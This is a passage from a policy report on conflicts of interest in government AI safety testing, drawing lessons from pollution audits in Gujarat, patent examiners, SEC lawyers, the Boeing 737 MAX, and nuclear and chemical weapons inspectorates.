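None of this money appears to reach AISI's testing teams. It goes directly to the organisations that employ the researchers, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, and only academic institutions, non-profits and companies may apply, which excludes AISI. The AWS credits are for the funded researchers' experiments, and OpenAI's grant is for those researchers' projects. AISI could remove any remaining doubt by publishing the fund's accounts, including who pays for its administration.

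Developers may still gain some goodwill. OpenAI's contribution equals about 8% of AISI's annual budget and made one of the institute's best-known programmes noticeably larger. A director who hoped for another gift would have a small reason to keep OpenAI happy. That reason may be getting weaker, because the fund may not run another round. In February AISI said applications would reopen in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

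### The case against doing both

Accountants call the danger of checking your own work the self-review threat. Since 2002, American law has barred accounting firms from designing financial information systems for listed companies they audit. An auditor who had designed the system would look for errors in the places she had already thought about, and any error she found would be partly her own fault.

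Both problems apply to AI safeguards. A tester who helped build a filter has already used her best ideas to strengthen it, so she has few left to attack it with. If it fails, her managers may ask why she did not see the weakness earlier. The developer can also cite her help in its defence, since an agency cannot easily condemn a design its own expert recommended.

The agency as a whole has a stake too. NIST credited CAISI's work for the security improvements that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2025, and said that the centre had "assisted American AI developers" for a year. An agency that counts improvements as its achievements will find it easier to report that a model has improved than to report that its help made no difference.

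### The case for early help

Supporters of cooperation can reply that testing is meant to make models safer, and that a flaw does least harm if the company fixes it before anyone outside can use the model. An auditor who waited until the product was finished would find the same flaw when it was expensive to fix and the release date was close.

Confidential help also encourages candour. Engineers will show a half-finished filter and a list of its known weaknesses to someone who is going to help, but would be foolish to show them to someone who is only there to grade it. AISI and CAISI obtained this kind of material in 2025. Specialists are also scarce, and a government that bans its few experts on biological misuse from advising developers wastes much of what they know.

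Supporters could add that because testers issue no certificates, there is no formal verdict to corrupt. That would change if Britain or Australia legally required independent checks, and a developer can already publish AISI's opinion that its safeguards have improved.

The reply is a good argument for early help, but it gives no reason why the person who helped should also deliver the final judgement. A hypothetical case shows what goes wrong when she does.

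### A tester certifies her own filter

Suppose a developer has a filter meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, and it stops 60% of each kind of attack. A government tester who knows four ways to disguise a harmful question spends a month helping the engineers train the filter against all four. It now stops 98% of attacks that use those disguises. Six months later, a new law requires a certificate that the filter stops at least 95% of attacks, and her agency asks her to run the test.

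She writes new attacks of the four kinds she knows, and the filter stops 98% of them. She certifies it in good faith.

A colleague who has never worked on the filter might think of a fifth disguise, against which it stops only 70% of attacks. If a quarter of his attacks use the fifth disguise and the rest use the other four, the overall score is:

0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 70% = 91%

The filter fails against a disguise the tester had not thought of. She did not favour the developer, but she could test only the disguises she had thought of, and the filter already handled those.

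Her month with the engineers was still worthwhile. Even on her colleague's harder test, the share of attacks that get through has fallen from 40% to 9%. If the agency had forbidden her to help, criminals would have faced the weaker filter for six months, and even an independent certificate would have come too late to stop them. So she should help the developer, and someone else should sign the certificate.

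Her colleague is also at a disadvantage, because he knows less about the filter. While working with the engineers, she may have learned that they switch it off in very long conversations to save money. He might never discover this alone and could pass a filter that is easy to avoid. The agency should therefore let him design and run his own attacks first, then give him her notes and let him run more. If he read the notes at the start, he might just repeat her four disguises. He should decide whether the filter passes, and the published report should mention her earlier role.

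### Separating the helpers from the judges

The easiest remedy is to bar anyone who suggested or designed a fix from evaluating it. AISI already follows a similar rule when it awards grants, where the research sponsors who help applicants do not sit on the panel that assesses them, and it could do the same when it tests models. Joint research would need a narrower rule. Someone who develops a monitoring method with Google would not evaluate Google's use of it, but could still test Gemini's hacking skills.

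The judges also need a different manager from the helpers, because a team leader who has told ministers that a partnership is going well will not welcome a report that the safeguard failed. AISI could probably run two teams in its larger fields, but CAISI is too small to do so easily.

CAISI could instead assess safeguards that AISI had helped to improve, and vice versa. The two institutes would have to agree on these roles before the work began. In 2025 both helped OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither was left as an uninvolved assessor. The American and British governments also want the institutes to exchange staff, so a tester who moved would have to avoid working on the same safeguards in her new job. The plan would work only while both institutes had access to the models, which Britain could not be sure of in 2026.

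If a certificate became a legal condition of release, having separate advice and testing teams under one director would not be enough. The director would be responsible for both the advice and the verdict, and a failed safeguard would reflect badly on the whole institute. The separate regulator that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has proposed would solve this, as long as it did not use the AISI specialists who had advised the developer. It could hire a few testers and pay outside evaluators to do the rest of the testing.

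Commercial deals need to be separated from testing at a level above AISI. The government could put AISI's access to models in a stand-alone agreement and leave data centres and school software to another minister. AISI's separate research agreement with Google DeepMind shows that such an agreement is feasible. Developers who want to pay for alignment research could give the money to UK Research and Innovation, a public research funder that already backs the Alignment Project, so that AISI's managers would have no reason to hope for gifts from them.

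The government as a whole would still want both investment and honest tests, and a prime minister can override any separation between departments. Fixing a publication date before testing starts would offer some protection, because anyone who wanted to delay an awkward report until a deal was signed would have to miss the deadline publicly.

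## Do close ties make inspectors lenient?

The arguments for keeping testers apart from developers rest mostly on reasoning about incentives. AISI keeps much of its work private and CAISI has stopped publishing, so outsiders can't easily check whether ties have changed any results. Other kinds of inspection have better records, and economists have compared what pollution auditors, patent examiners, credit analysts and government lawyers decided with what they stood to gain. Some of those studied were lenient towards a company that paid them or might later hire them, but others were stricter.

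### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator.

Under strict formal rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so it could replace one who reported honestly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably took no measurements.

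In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new auditing system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the system for two years. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, whatever the auditor reported. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

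Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors had apparently made up figures that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

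Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants in the new system, so better auditors joining the new system can't fully explain the improvement.

Pollution was also lower at plants in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in waste water, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. An honest report put these plants at the greatest risk of punishment, because the regulator usually threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their power, but rarely did so for small violations. The estimate is somewhat fragile,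 since it falls to 0.11 if the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings, several of which came from very dirty plants under the old system.

The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, paying auditors from a pool would not stop plants from choosing lenient ones. If nobody checked the readings, auditors could take the higher fee and still invent figures.

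There is limited evidence on the separate effects of two of the parts, the accuracy bonuses and the back-checks. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the old system, when the bonuses began. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at plants under the old system. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonuses, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could explain the rise. They describe the evidence on back-checks as tentative.

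Developers do not pay AISI or CAISI for tests, so the results on payment matter more for private evaluators, whom developers often hire directly. The closest parallel for government testers is access, since a developer can withhold its next model from a strict tester much as a plant in Gujarat could drop a strict auditor. The Gujarat results suggest that certification and rotation do little to protect honest inspectors if the inspected company can still get rid of them.

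### Pleasing an employer or impressing it

A developer can also influence a government tester by offering her a job later. There are two main theories about how this prospect affects inspectors. The first is that they go easy on companies that might hire them. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) quotes the congressman Barney Frank, who made this argument about credit-rating analysts after the financial crisis. He said that being critical of a company and then hoping to work for it "goes against what we know about human nature".

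The rival theory is that a government lawyer who hopes to join a private firm works harder, because a tough record shows how good she is. Which effect is stronger should depend on what employers want. A law firm will value contacts and goodwill if it needs someone to call former colleagues in government, but it will look for a record of strong cases if it needs someone who knows how the government builds them.

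The same tester could respond in both ways. She might study a new kind of jailbreak to improve her job prospects across the industry and still soften her report on one favoured company.

### Patent examiners

American patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Supervisors must approve their decisions but usually do so with little scrutiny. Many examiners leave after a few years for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file applications for inventors.

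Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about a million patent applications to the examiners who judged them and the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. In a 2024 revision, they estimate that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, or about 8 to 12 extra patents per 100 applications.

The patent office assigns applications within each speciality more or less at random, so examiners could not pick easy ones from a favoured firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann also compared each examiner's decisions on applications from her future employer with her decisions on those from other firms, so an examiner who was lenient with everyone would not distort the result.

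Examiners favoured the firm that later hired them and other firms close to it, where they might equally have hoped to work. They also favoured firms near their old universities, which they had chosen before they judged any applications. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. This pattern suggests that examiners did not approve more of a firm's applications simply because they admired its work, which could also have made them want to work there.

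The extra patents seem to have been worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality.

This is strong evidence that the prospect of a job can bias an official's decisions, though the study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not claim that examiners and firms made secret deals, since a tacit understanding would produce the same pattern. They also warn that their results alone do not justify banning such moves. A ban could put off good recruits, and the hope of a better job might make examiners work harder overall.

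### Credit analysts and securities lawyers

Credit-rating analysts judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and some later join companies they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared these analysts' ratings with those that other agencies gave the same companies. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they changed jobs, but there was no sign that they inflated other companies' ratings. The effect was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

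In *The job rating game*, Kempf (2020) studied analysts who rated securities backed by pools of loans. Investment banks hired the more accurate analysts more often, and analysts became more accurate when their chances of being hired rose. In an earlier version of the paper, she also found some favouritism towards future employers, so the prospect of being hired may encourage both accuracy and favouritism in the same group of analysts.

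Since 2010, US law has required credit rating agencies to disclose when an analyst joins a company she helped rate, and to review her earlier work on that company. This is a precedent for reviewing an AI tester's reports on a developer when the tester leaves to work there.

The evidence that career hopes make officials stricter comes mainly from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American financial law. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later moved to private law firms. The researchers measured strictness by the damages the SEC collected, whether it referred a case for criminal prosecution, and whether it charged the company's chief executive.

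Lawyers who later left for private firms won larger damages, in cases that involved damages, but were otherwise no tougher than their colleagues. The difference was clearest among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. When a lawyer's later employer ranked at the 75th percentile for such work, rather than in the middle of the range, the lawyer's cases brought 28% more in damages. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were each about 7% more likely.

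However, lawyers who joined these specialist firms had weaker enforcement records on some measures if they had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. Those employers may have valued contacts more than a tough record.

The study also looked at lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms and found no systematic difference in their results. This supports treating a tester's past job at a developer as less of a problem than a current one. But the sample was small, and these lawyers had worked for law firms, not necessarily for the companies they were prosecuting.

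The main weakness of the SEC study is that it covers only cases the SEC decided to bring. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have dropped an investigation before it reached court, and the data would not show it. The best lawyers may also win more and get more job offers. The researchers tried to control for ability but could not measure it directly. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) described the research on departing SEC staff as inconclusive.

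The patent and SEC results may conflict less than they seem to. Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at how patent examiners treated the firm that later hired them, while deHaan and colleagues looked at how tough departing SEC lawyers were in general.

An ambitious tester could be both tougher and biased. In an invented example, five developers each submit a model with 20 flaws. A tester who plans to stay in government finds and reports 10 flaws in each model, or 50 in total. His colleague wants a job in industry, so she works harder and finds 12 in each, but she leaves three out of her report on the company she hopes to join. She reports 57 flaws in total, but only 9 for that company, one fewer than he does. Researchers who compared only the totals would conclude that her ambition improved testing, but they would find the bias if they compared the results for each company.

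### The Boeing 737 MAX

None of these studies covers inspectors who rely on the inspected company's own engineers. The best-known example is the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a flight-control system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

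U.S. law lets the FAA delegate some certification work to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing selected and paid the engineers who did this work, and they were supposed to represent the FAA while checking their employer's designs.

In 2019 a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development without making this clear to the FAA's certification engineers. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training standards. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

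A US House committee found that some Boeing engineers who represented the FAA knew of safety concerns and did not pass them on. It also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the FAA representatives who responded said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

It is reasonable to infer that these engineers kept quiet because Boeing employed them, but some may have thought that the problems were minor or that someone else had reported them. The FAA's own staff might also have missed the flaw if the agency had kept the work, because they would have relied on the same incomplete information from Boeing. An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary defended the delegation system in 2020. The House committee was much more critical and blamed both Boeing's secrecy and the FAA's weak oversight.

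Congress kept delegation but changed the rules in December 2020. It gave the FAA a say in which employees could represent it, and set penalties for managers who interfered with those employees' work.

AISI and CAISI rely on developers less heavily than the FAA relied on Boeing, because they do not let a developer's employees approve a model on their behalf. But like the FAA, they face the risk that a company will change its product after inspectors have formed a view of it. Boeing did this with MCAS, and a developer can do it by continuing to train a model after sending a checkpoint. Even an inspector with no ties to the company might not notice.

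### Would AI testers behave the same way?

The patent results would apply best to AI testing if individual testers had as much discretion as patent examiners. AISI's testers work in teams and draft parts of their reports before they receive the model, so each has less opportunity to favour a company. But a tester could still do so by not suggesting an attack, and colleagues may not notice the omission.

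A potential employer also has to know which inspectors were lenient. Law firms can see a patent examiner's name on the cover page of the letters they receive from the patent office. Developers may know testers even better, because engineers who work closely with a government's testers, as OpenAI's did with AISI's in 2025, probably learn who is most skilled and who is easiest to deal with.

The risk of leniency also depends on what developers want from former testers. Testers who hope for a job attacking a developer's own models have good reason to be thorough, much like the SEC lawyers who joined specialist firms. Developers may value a senior official more for her contacts. If so, leniency is a bigger risk among the managers who approve reports than among the people who attack the models. This is speculative, because the SEC study covered trial lawyers and not the agency's leaders.

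A tester also gains little from being rigorous if nobody can see it. Other companies can judge AISI's work when it publishes a serious jailbreak, but they can't judge a classified report that CAISI gives to another agency. Mistakes are also easier to spot in some fields than others. Outsiders might find a missed jailbreak within days of a model's release, but could take much longer to discover that testers had underestimated the model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

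Even if better incentives made AI testers more accurate, developers might not respond as the plants in Gujarat did, because AISI and CAISI can't shut a developer down. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution when the regulator, which could close them, began to get honest reports.

It is unclear whether anyone has directly measured bias in AI testers. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that developers largely control what outside evaluators assess, who pays them and what becomes public. That is a good reason to suspect bias, but we can't infer from it how large any bias is or whether it affects government testers.

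AISI is known to have tested only a few dozen models, far too few to measure leniency by comparing whole reports. The smaller patent estimate was about 8.5 percentage points, in a system that granted 63% of applications. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a bias of that size, a study would need almost 500 decisions from officials with ties and as many from officials without them.

Researchers could instead study how testers grade individual answers, since a single test can produce hundreds of them. They could randomly label ambiguous answers to dangerous questions as coming from one developer or another. If former OpenAI employees graded the same answers more gently when they were labeled as OpenAI's, and other testers did not, the difference would directly measure bias. AISI could run this experiment without any developer's permission by using answers from models that are already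 public, though it would not detect bias in which attacks testers choose or how they word a summary.

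## Who may serve as a nuclear or chemical weapons inspector?

The governments that founded the IAEA in 1957 and the OPCW in 1997 assumed, without waiting for proof, that some inspectors would be tempted to favour their own countries. They therefore wrote rules on whom the organisations may hire, whose orders inspectors follow and what inspectors may reveal. The main rules are in the IAEA's Statute, the treaty that created the agency, and in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW applies. Staff regulations add some of the details. There are fewer written rules on nationality than one might expect, and much depends on custom.

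### Recruitment

Both treaties require each organisation's head to recruit above all for "efficiency", "competence" and "integrity", words their drafters borrowed from the UN Charter. The head must also give due regard to hiring from as many parts of the world as possible, but this comes second, so in principle the head can't choose a weak candidate just because nobody from that person's country works there. NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat* reports some 2,560 employees from over 125 countries, although only a few hundred are inspectors.

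Recruiting inspectors from many countries gives some protection against bias. If most inspectors came from three or four allied countries, they might share those countries' suspicions and blind spots, and there would be few colleagues from elsewhere to notice.

When hiring, the IAEA's head must also consider how much each member contributes to the agency, which gives the countries that pay most a claim to more posts. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such rule. The IAEA's rule may make little difference, because many of these countries also have large nuclear industries and therefore plenty of qualified candidates.

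The OPCW's one absolute rule on nationality is that only citizens of states that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention may serve as its director-general, as inspectors, or as other professional and clerical staff. Egyptians, Israelis and North Koreans are therefore ineligible. The rule ensures that every inspector comes from a country that has accepted the same inspections, but it does little to keep inspectors impartial, since an Egyptian chemist could be as fair as a Brazilian one. The IAEA Statute has no such rule.

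### Loyalty and outside interests

Inspectors at both organisations are international civil servants, so they work for the organisation and not for their own country. A 1959 edition of the IAEA's staff regulations described their responsibilities as "exclusively international", and the OPCW later adopted the same phrase. The OPCW's *Staff Regulations and Interim Staff Rules* require employees to put their loyalty to the organisation above all other ties and to stay independent of any outside "person, entity or authority", which includes companies as well as governments.

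Both treaties forbid staff to seek or receive instructions from any outside source, and member states promise in return not to try to influence them. A foreign ministry breaks its country's promise if it calls one of its nationals at the OPCW and tells her what to find, and she breaks the rule herself if she calls the ministry to ask. The rule for staff is easier to enforce, because the director-general can discipline an inspector but can do little to a government except complain.

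These rules protect inspectors from any single government better than from governments acting together. The IAEA's director general works under the control of a 35-country Board of Governors. The OPCW's director-general answers to a conference of all its members and to a 41-country Executive Council.

The written rules on outside interests are less extensive. OPCW staff must put their whole working time at the director-general's disposal, which rules out a second job at a chemical company. The director-general may ask them at any time about facts from before their appointment that bear on their integrity. The regulations also contain rules on incompatible activities, outside interests and family relationships. The convention adds only that members of an inspection team may not do professional or commercial work for personal profit in the country they are inspecting.

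Neither treaty mentions shares. An inspector who owned stock in the company whose pesticide plant she was inspecting would break no article of the chemical weapons convention, leaving the conflict to the staff rules and her managers. The drafters worried mainly that inspectors would serve governments, whereas the bigger worry with AI testers is that they will serve companies. The terms Ian Hogarth accepted in Britain, including the sale of his Anthropic stake, are more precise about ties to companies than either treaty.

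### May inspectors inspect their own country?

The IAEA Statute does not forbid inspectors from working in their own countries. Under Article XII, the agency consults a state and then designates the people who may inspect there. Neither that article nor Article VII, on staff, mentions an inspector's nationality, so an inspector could lawfully examine reactors in her own country if the agency proposed it and her government did not object. The agency seems to avoid this in practice, but only by custom, and its managers could make an exception without amending the Statute.

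The custom makes sense because an inspector working in her own country could suffer far more for an honest report than a foreigner would. She remains subject to that country's police and courts in ordinary life, her family may live there, and she may want a job in its nuclear industry when she leaves the agency. The argument against the custom is mostly practical. A Japanese inspector, for example, can read a Japanese plant's records without an interpreter and may know how such plants normally run. The agency can get some of that benefit by having her train or advise the colleagues who do the inspection.

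The OPCW's rules depend on the type of inspection. For routine inspections, such as those of commercial chemical plants, the convention requires the organisation to tell each state the inspectors' names, nationalities and professional experience, but does not bar inspectors from inspecting their own countries. Managers have to decide whether to send them there, as at the IAEA.

The rules are different for challenge inspections, in which one member state accuses another of breaking the convention and the OPCW can send a team to any site on as little as 12 hours' notice. The convention states that "no national" of the accusing or the inspected state may join the team, which is the clearest rule on nationality in either treaty. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so the rule is untested.

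The accusing state may still propose an observer, who can be one of its own nationals. The inspected state should normally accept the observer, but if it refuses, the final report must record the refusal. Throughout the inspection, she can talk to her embassy and make recommendations, and the inspectors must keep her informed of what they find. They decide how much weight to give her advice, and she has no part in the verdict.

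A third type of inspection investigates the alleged use of chemical weapons. The director-general picks the team from inspectors already designated for challenge inspections, and can add outside specialists from a standing list if the staff lack the necessary skills. The provisions for these investigations don't repeat the ban on nationals of the two states, so lawyers could dispute whether it applies. A director-general who wanted the findings to be credible would probably follow it anyway.

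Suppose country A accuses country B of making nerve agent at a pesticide factory, and the OPCW has 100 inspectors designated for challenge inspections, six from A and four from B. The ban on nationals requires the director-general to leave out those ten. It still lets him choose an inspector from A's closest military ally, who might share A's suspicions, one who spent ten years at a rival pesticide company, or a citizen of a third country who grew up in B and has relatives there. The ban's advantage is that anyone can check a passport within minutes, whereas judging friendships, careers and family ties takes time that a team leaving the same day does not have. The director-general can also leave out doubtful candidates on his own initiative, and with 90 people to choose from, he has enough inspectors to do so.

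### Nationals barred by the United States

American law bars IAEA inspectors from entering the country to carry out inspections if they are nationals of a country that the secretary of state has designated as a sponsor of terrorism (OpenJurist, *22 USC 8162*). The list has included Iran, Cuba and North Korea. The ban applies to inspections under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access, and under related safeguards agreements. The same law requires American officials to accompany inspectors at all times during Additional Protocol inspections. The president must also ensure that counterintelligence risks at the inspected sites are assessed at least every five years.

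Congress wrote this ban to protect American secrets, not to test inspectors for bias, so it would automatically exclude even an Iranian inspector with a spotless record after 15 years in Vienna. The ban does little direct harm because the agency can easily send someone else. But it is in tension with the principle that inspectors serve no country, because it treats them as possible agents of the governments they have promised not to obey. The Statute's own rule on escorts is milder, since it lets a state send officials along only if they don't delay or obstruct the inspectors.

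### Secrecy and the seven-year limit

An inspector at a chemical plant may learn how its owner makes a valuable product more cheaply than competitors. The convention has detailed rules to stop her passing this on. Each job description must specify how much confidential information the employee may see, and a state must receive at least 30 days' notice before an employee gets clearance to read confidential information about it. Inspectors may not keep records of information they come across that is unrelated to compliance. When managers assess an employee's work, they must consider how well she has protected secrets.

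An OPCW inspector's duty of secrecy continues indefinitely after she leaves. Each employee also signs a personal secrecy agreement that covers her employment and the five years after it. OPCW (2015) contains the standard text. The IAEA Statute is briefer and forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work.

A former inspector who breaks these rules is hard to punish, because the director-general can no longer dismiss her. He can waive her immunity from prosecution in serious cases, but then a national court has to act. A company that loses a trade secret cannot recover its losses from the OPCW, because the convention exempts the organisation from liability for breaches by its staff.

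Secrecy rules limit what former inspectors may reveal but do not restrict where they work next, and neither treaty imposes a cooling-off period. An inspector could go straight from the OPCW to a chemical company, provided she did not disclose its competitors' secrets. Nobody could easily tell whether what she had seen influenced her advice to her new colleagues.

This matters more at the OPCW because it calls itself a "non-career organisation" and limits nearly all its professional staff to seven years. The IAEA also normally expects professional staff to leave after about seven years, although it keeps some specialists longer. Regular turnover spreads the jobs among more countries and prevents inspectors from spending decades with the same plant managers. It also means an inspector in her sixth year is looking for work, quite possibly with a government or company she inspects. The patent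 examiners who favoured their future employers had the same incentive.

The limit also means that the OPCW keeps losing experienced people. In 2023 its members allowed the director-general to give up to ten employees extra time. The Executive Council went further in *Amendment of the OPCW Tenure Policy to Allow Rehiring on an Exceptional Basis* (OPCW, 2025), which allows him to open some posts to former staff. They should normally have been away for at least three years, and he may rehire each person only once, for up to seven more years. No more than 20 people can hold such posts at a time. The council will review the policy in 2027.

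The three-year gap could itself create a conflict of interest. A chemist might serve seven years as an inspector, work for a chemical company for three, and return to inspect that company's plants. The decision does not prohibit this, so the director-general would have to avoid assigning her to inspect her recent employer.

### Experts on loan in Iraq

Rules on loyalty mean less if someone outside the inspecting body pays the inspector. The best-known example is the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The OPCW did not yet exist, and the people who knew how to take apart a nerve-gas shell or recognise a weapons laboratory mostly worked for national armies, defence laboratories and intelligence agencies. Governments lent them to the commission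 and usually kept paying their salaries.

The arrangement helped UNSCOM oversee the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and press Iraq into admitting, in 1995, that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. Governments also supplied spy-plane flights and intelligence that a UN office could not have obtained by itself.

But Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. In January 1999 American newspapers reported, citing US officials, that American intelligence agents had worked undercover on the teams. Later reports said American agencies had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling the commission's leaders. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led the commission, denied that it had spied for any country.

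Some of this information-gathering had two uses, because the Iraqi units that hid documents and equipment also protected Saddam Hussein. A recording of their radio traffic could lead an inspector to a hidden archive and also help the American air force find his guards. An expert on loan to the UN, whose salary and next posting came from a defence ministry, had an obvious reason to share the recording with that ministry. Most experts on loan may never have done so, but Iraq could not tell which ones had, and the reports gave it a credible excuse to treat all of them as spies.

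UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never went back. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Resolution 1284 required UNMOVIC to treat its staff as international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from outside the UN. The UN hired them on its own contracts and paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA who led UNMOVIC, accepted tips from national intelligence agencies but insisted on giving them nothing in return.

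UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, and the American-led search after the invasion found no such stocks either. The evidence that the new employment rules produced this accuracy is weak, because UNSCOM, with its borrowed experts, had already overseen the destruction of most of the weapons, and there was little left for any inspector to find. The rules more clearly helped UNMOVIC's reputation, since it faced no spying scandal like UNSCOM's during its short time in Iraq.

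Inspectors on UN contracts could also keep ties to an employer at home. An inspector could take leave from a defence laboratory, work for UNMOVIC for two years, and then return to the laboratory. The UN paid her and gave her orders, but the laboratory might later decide whether to promote her. An AI company's engineer who joined CAISI through the US Tech Force would be in a similar position, and her stock in the company would also continue to vest.

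### Experts whom governments still fund

Governments have been able to lend people to the IAEA from the start. A June 1957 paper from the IAEA's preparatory commission proposed that the agency appoint staff directly or by secondment, for terms of up to five years, and that staff take direction only from the director general. The Statute lets members provide services and equipment, and several still pay for "cost-free experts", so called because they are not paid from the agency's regular budget.

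In the department that runs inspections, these experts mostly develop equipment and software, analyse data or train staff. They generally work under the agency's managers and its confidentiality rules. This makes them less risky than UNSCOM's borrowed inspectors, who collected information on the ground and made up most of the teams.

Experts paid for by individual countries can still influence inspections. Suppose a country with many nuclear plants pays for an engineer who designs the software that checks surveillance footage. She learns which kinds of movement the software misses, and in two years she may be back in her country's nuclear ministry. Donor countries also choose which posts to fund. If they pay for experts on uranium enrichment and nobody pays for experts on research reactors, the agency will get better at finding the violations that worry the donors.

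Developing countries raised a similar objection in the 1990s, when rich governments lent UN headquarters large numbers of free staff. They said this gave the lenders extra influence and took jobs from people from other countries. In 1997 the General Assembly restricted the practice to exceptional cases. The IAEA has kept its cost-free experts, presumably because it would otherwise have to do without many of them. A reasonable compromise would be to let these experts build tools but have regular staff evaluate the findings about any country, and to publish a list of who pays for each expert.

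### The removal of José Bustani

Even strict rules for inspectors don't protect their director. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997, and its members reappointed him unanimously in 2000 for a term that would have run until 2005. Early in 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, demanded that he go. American officials accused him of financial mismanagement and launching ill-considered initiatives without consulting members. Bustani believed the real reason was Iraq. He had been trying to persuade it to join the convention, which would have brought his inspectors into the country and perhaps weakened the American case for war.

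The United States first asked the Executive Council for a vote of no confidence in Bustani. The motion needed two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, but received only 17, with 5 against and 18 abstaining. In April the United States took the matter to a special session of the full conference, where a two-thirds majority of those "present and voting" is enough. There 48 countries voted to dismiss him, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. Because abstentions did not count, the motion passed with the support of only about a third of the OPCW's 145 members.

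The voting rule made it easy for governments to avoid taking sides. An abstention had the same effect as a vote for Bustani in the council, but it helped to remove him in the conference. If the conference had required the votes of two-thirds of all its members, the Americans would have needed 97, about twice as many as they got.

Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled the dismissal unlawful. It found that the conference had given only vague reasons and had not followed a fair procedure, and it warned that international officials could not be independent if member states could dismiss them in this way. It awarded him €50,000 in damages and pay for the rest of his term. But by then Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had been running the OPCW for almost a year, and the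 invasion of Iraq was over.

The convention gave Bustani a fixed four-year term and contained no procedure for cutting it short, and each member had promised not to try to influence him. His opponents could remove him despite these protections because the governments that had made the promise also controlled the votes and the money. The tribunal could compensate him afterwards but could not stop the vote. The conference could have investigated the Americans' complaints about his management and let him answer them before it decided.

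American pressure doesn't always succeed. The United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA head who had disputed its claims that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. But his reappointment required the approval of the agency's board, where the United States found too little support for replacing him. It dropped its opposition, and the board reappointed him in 2005.

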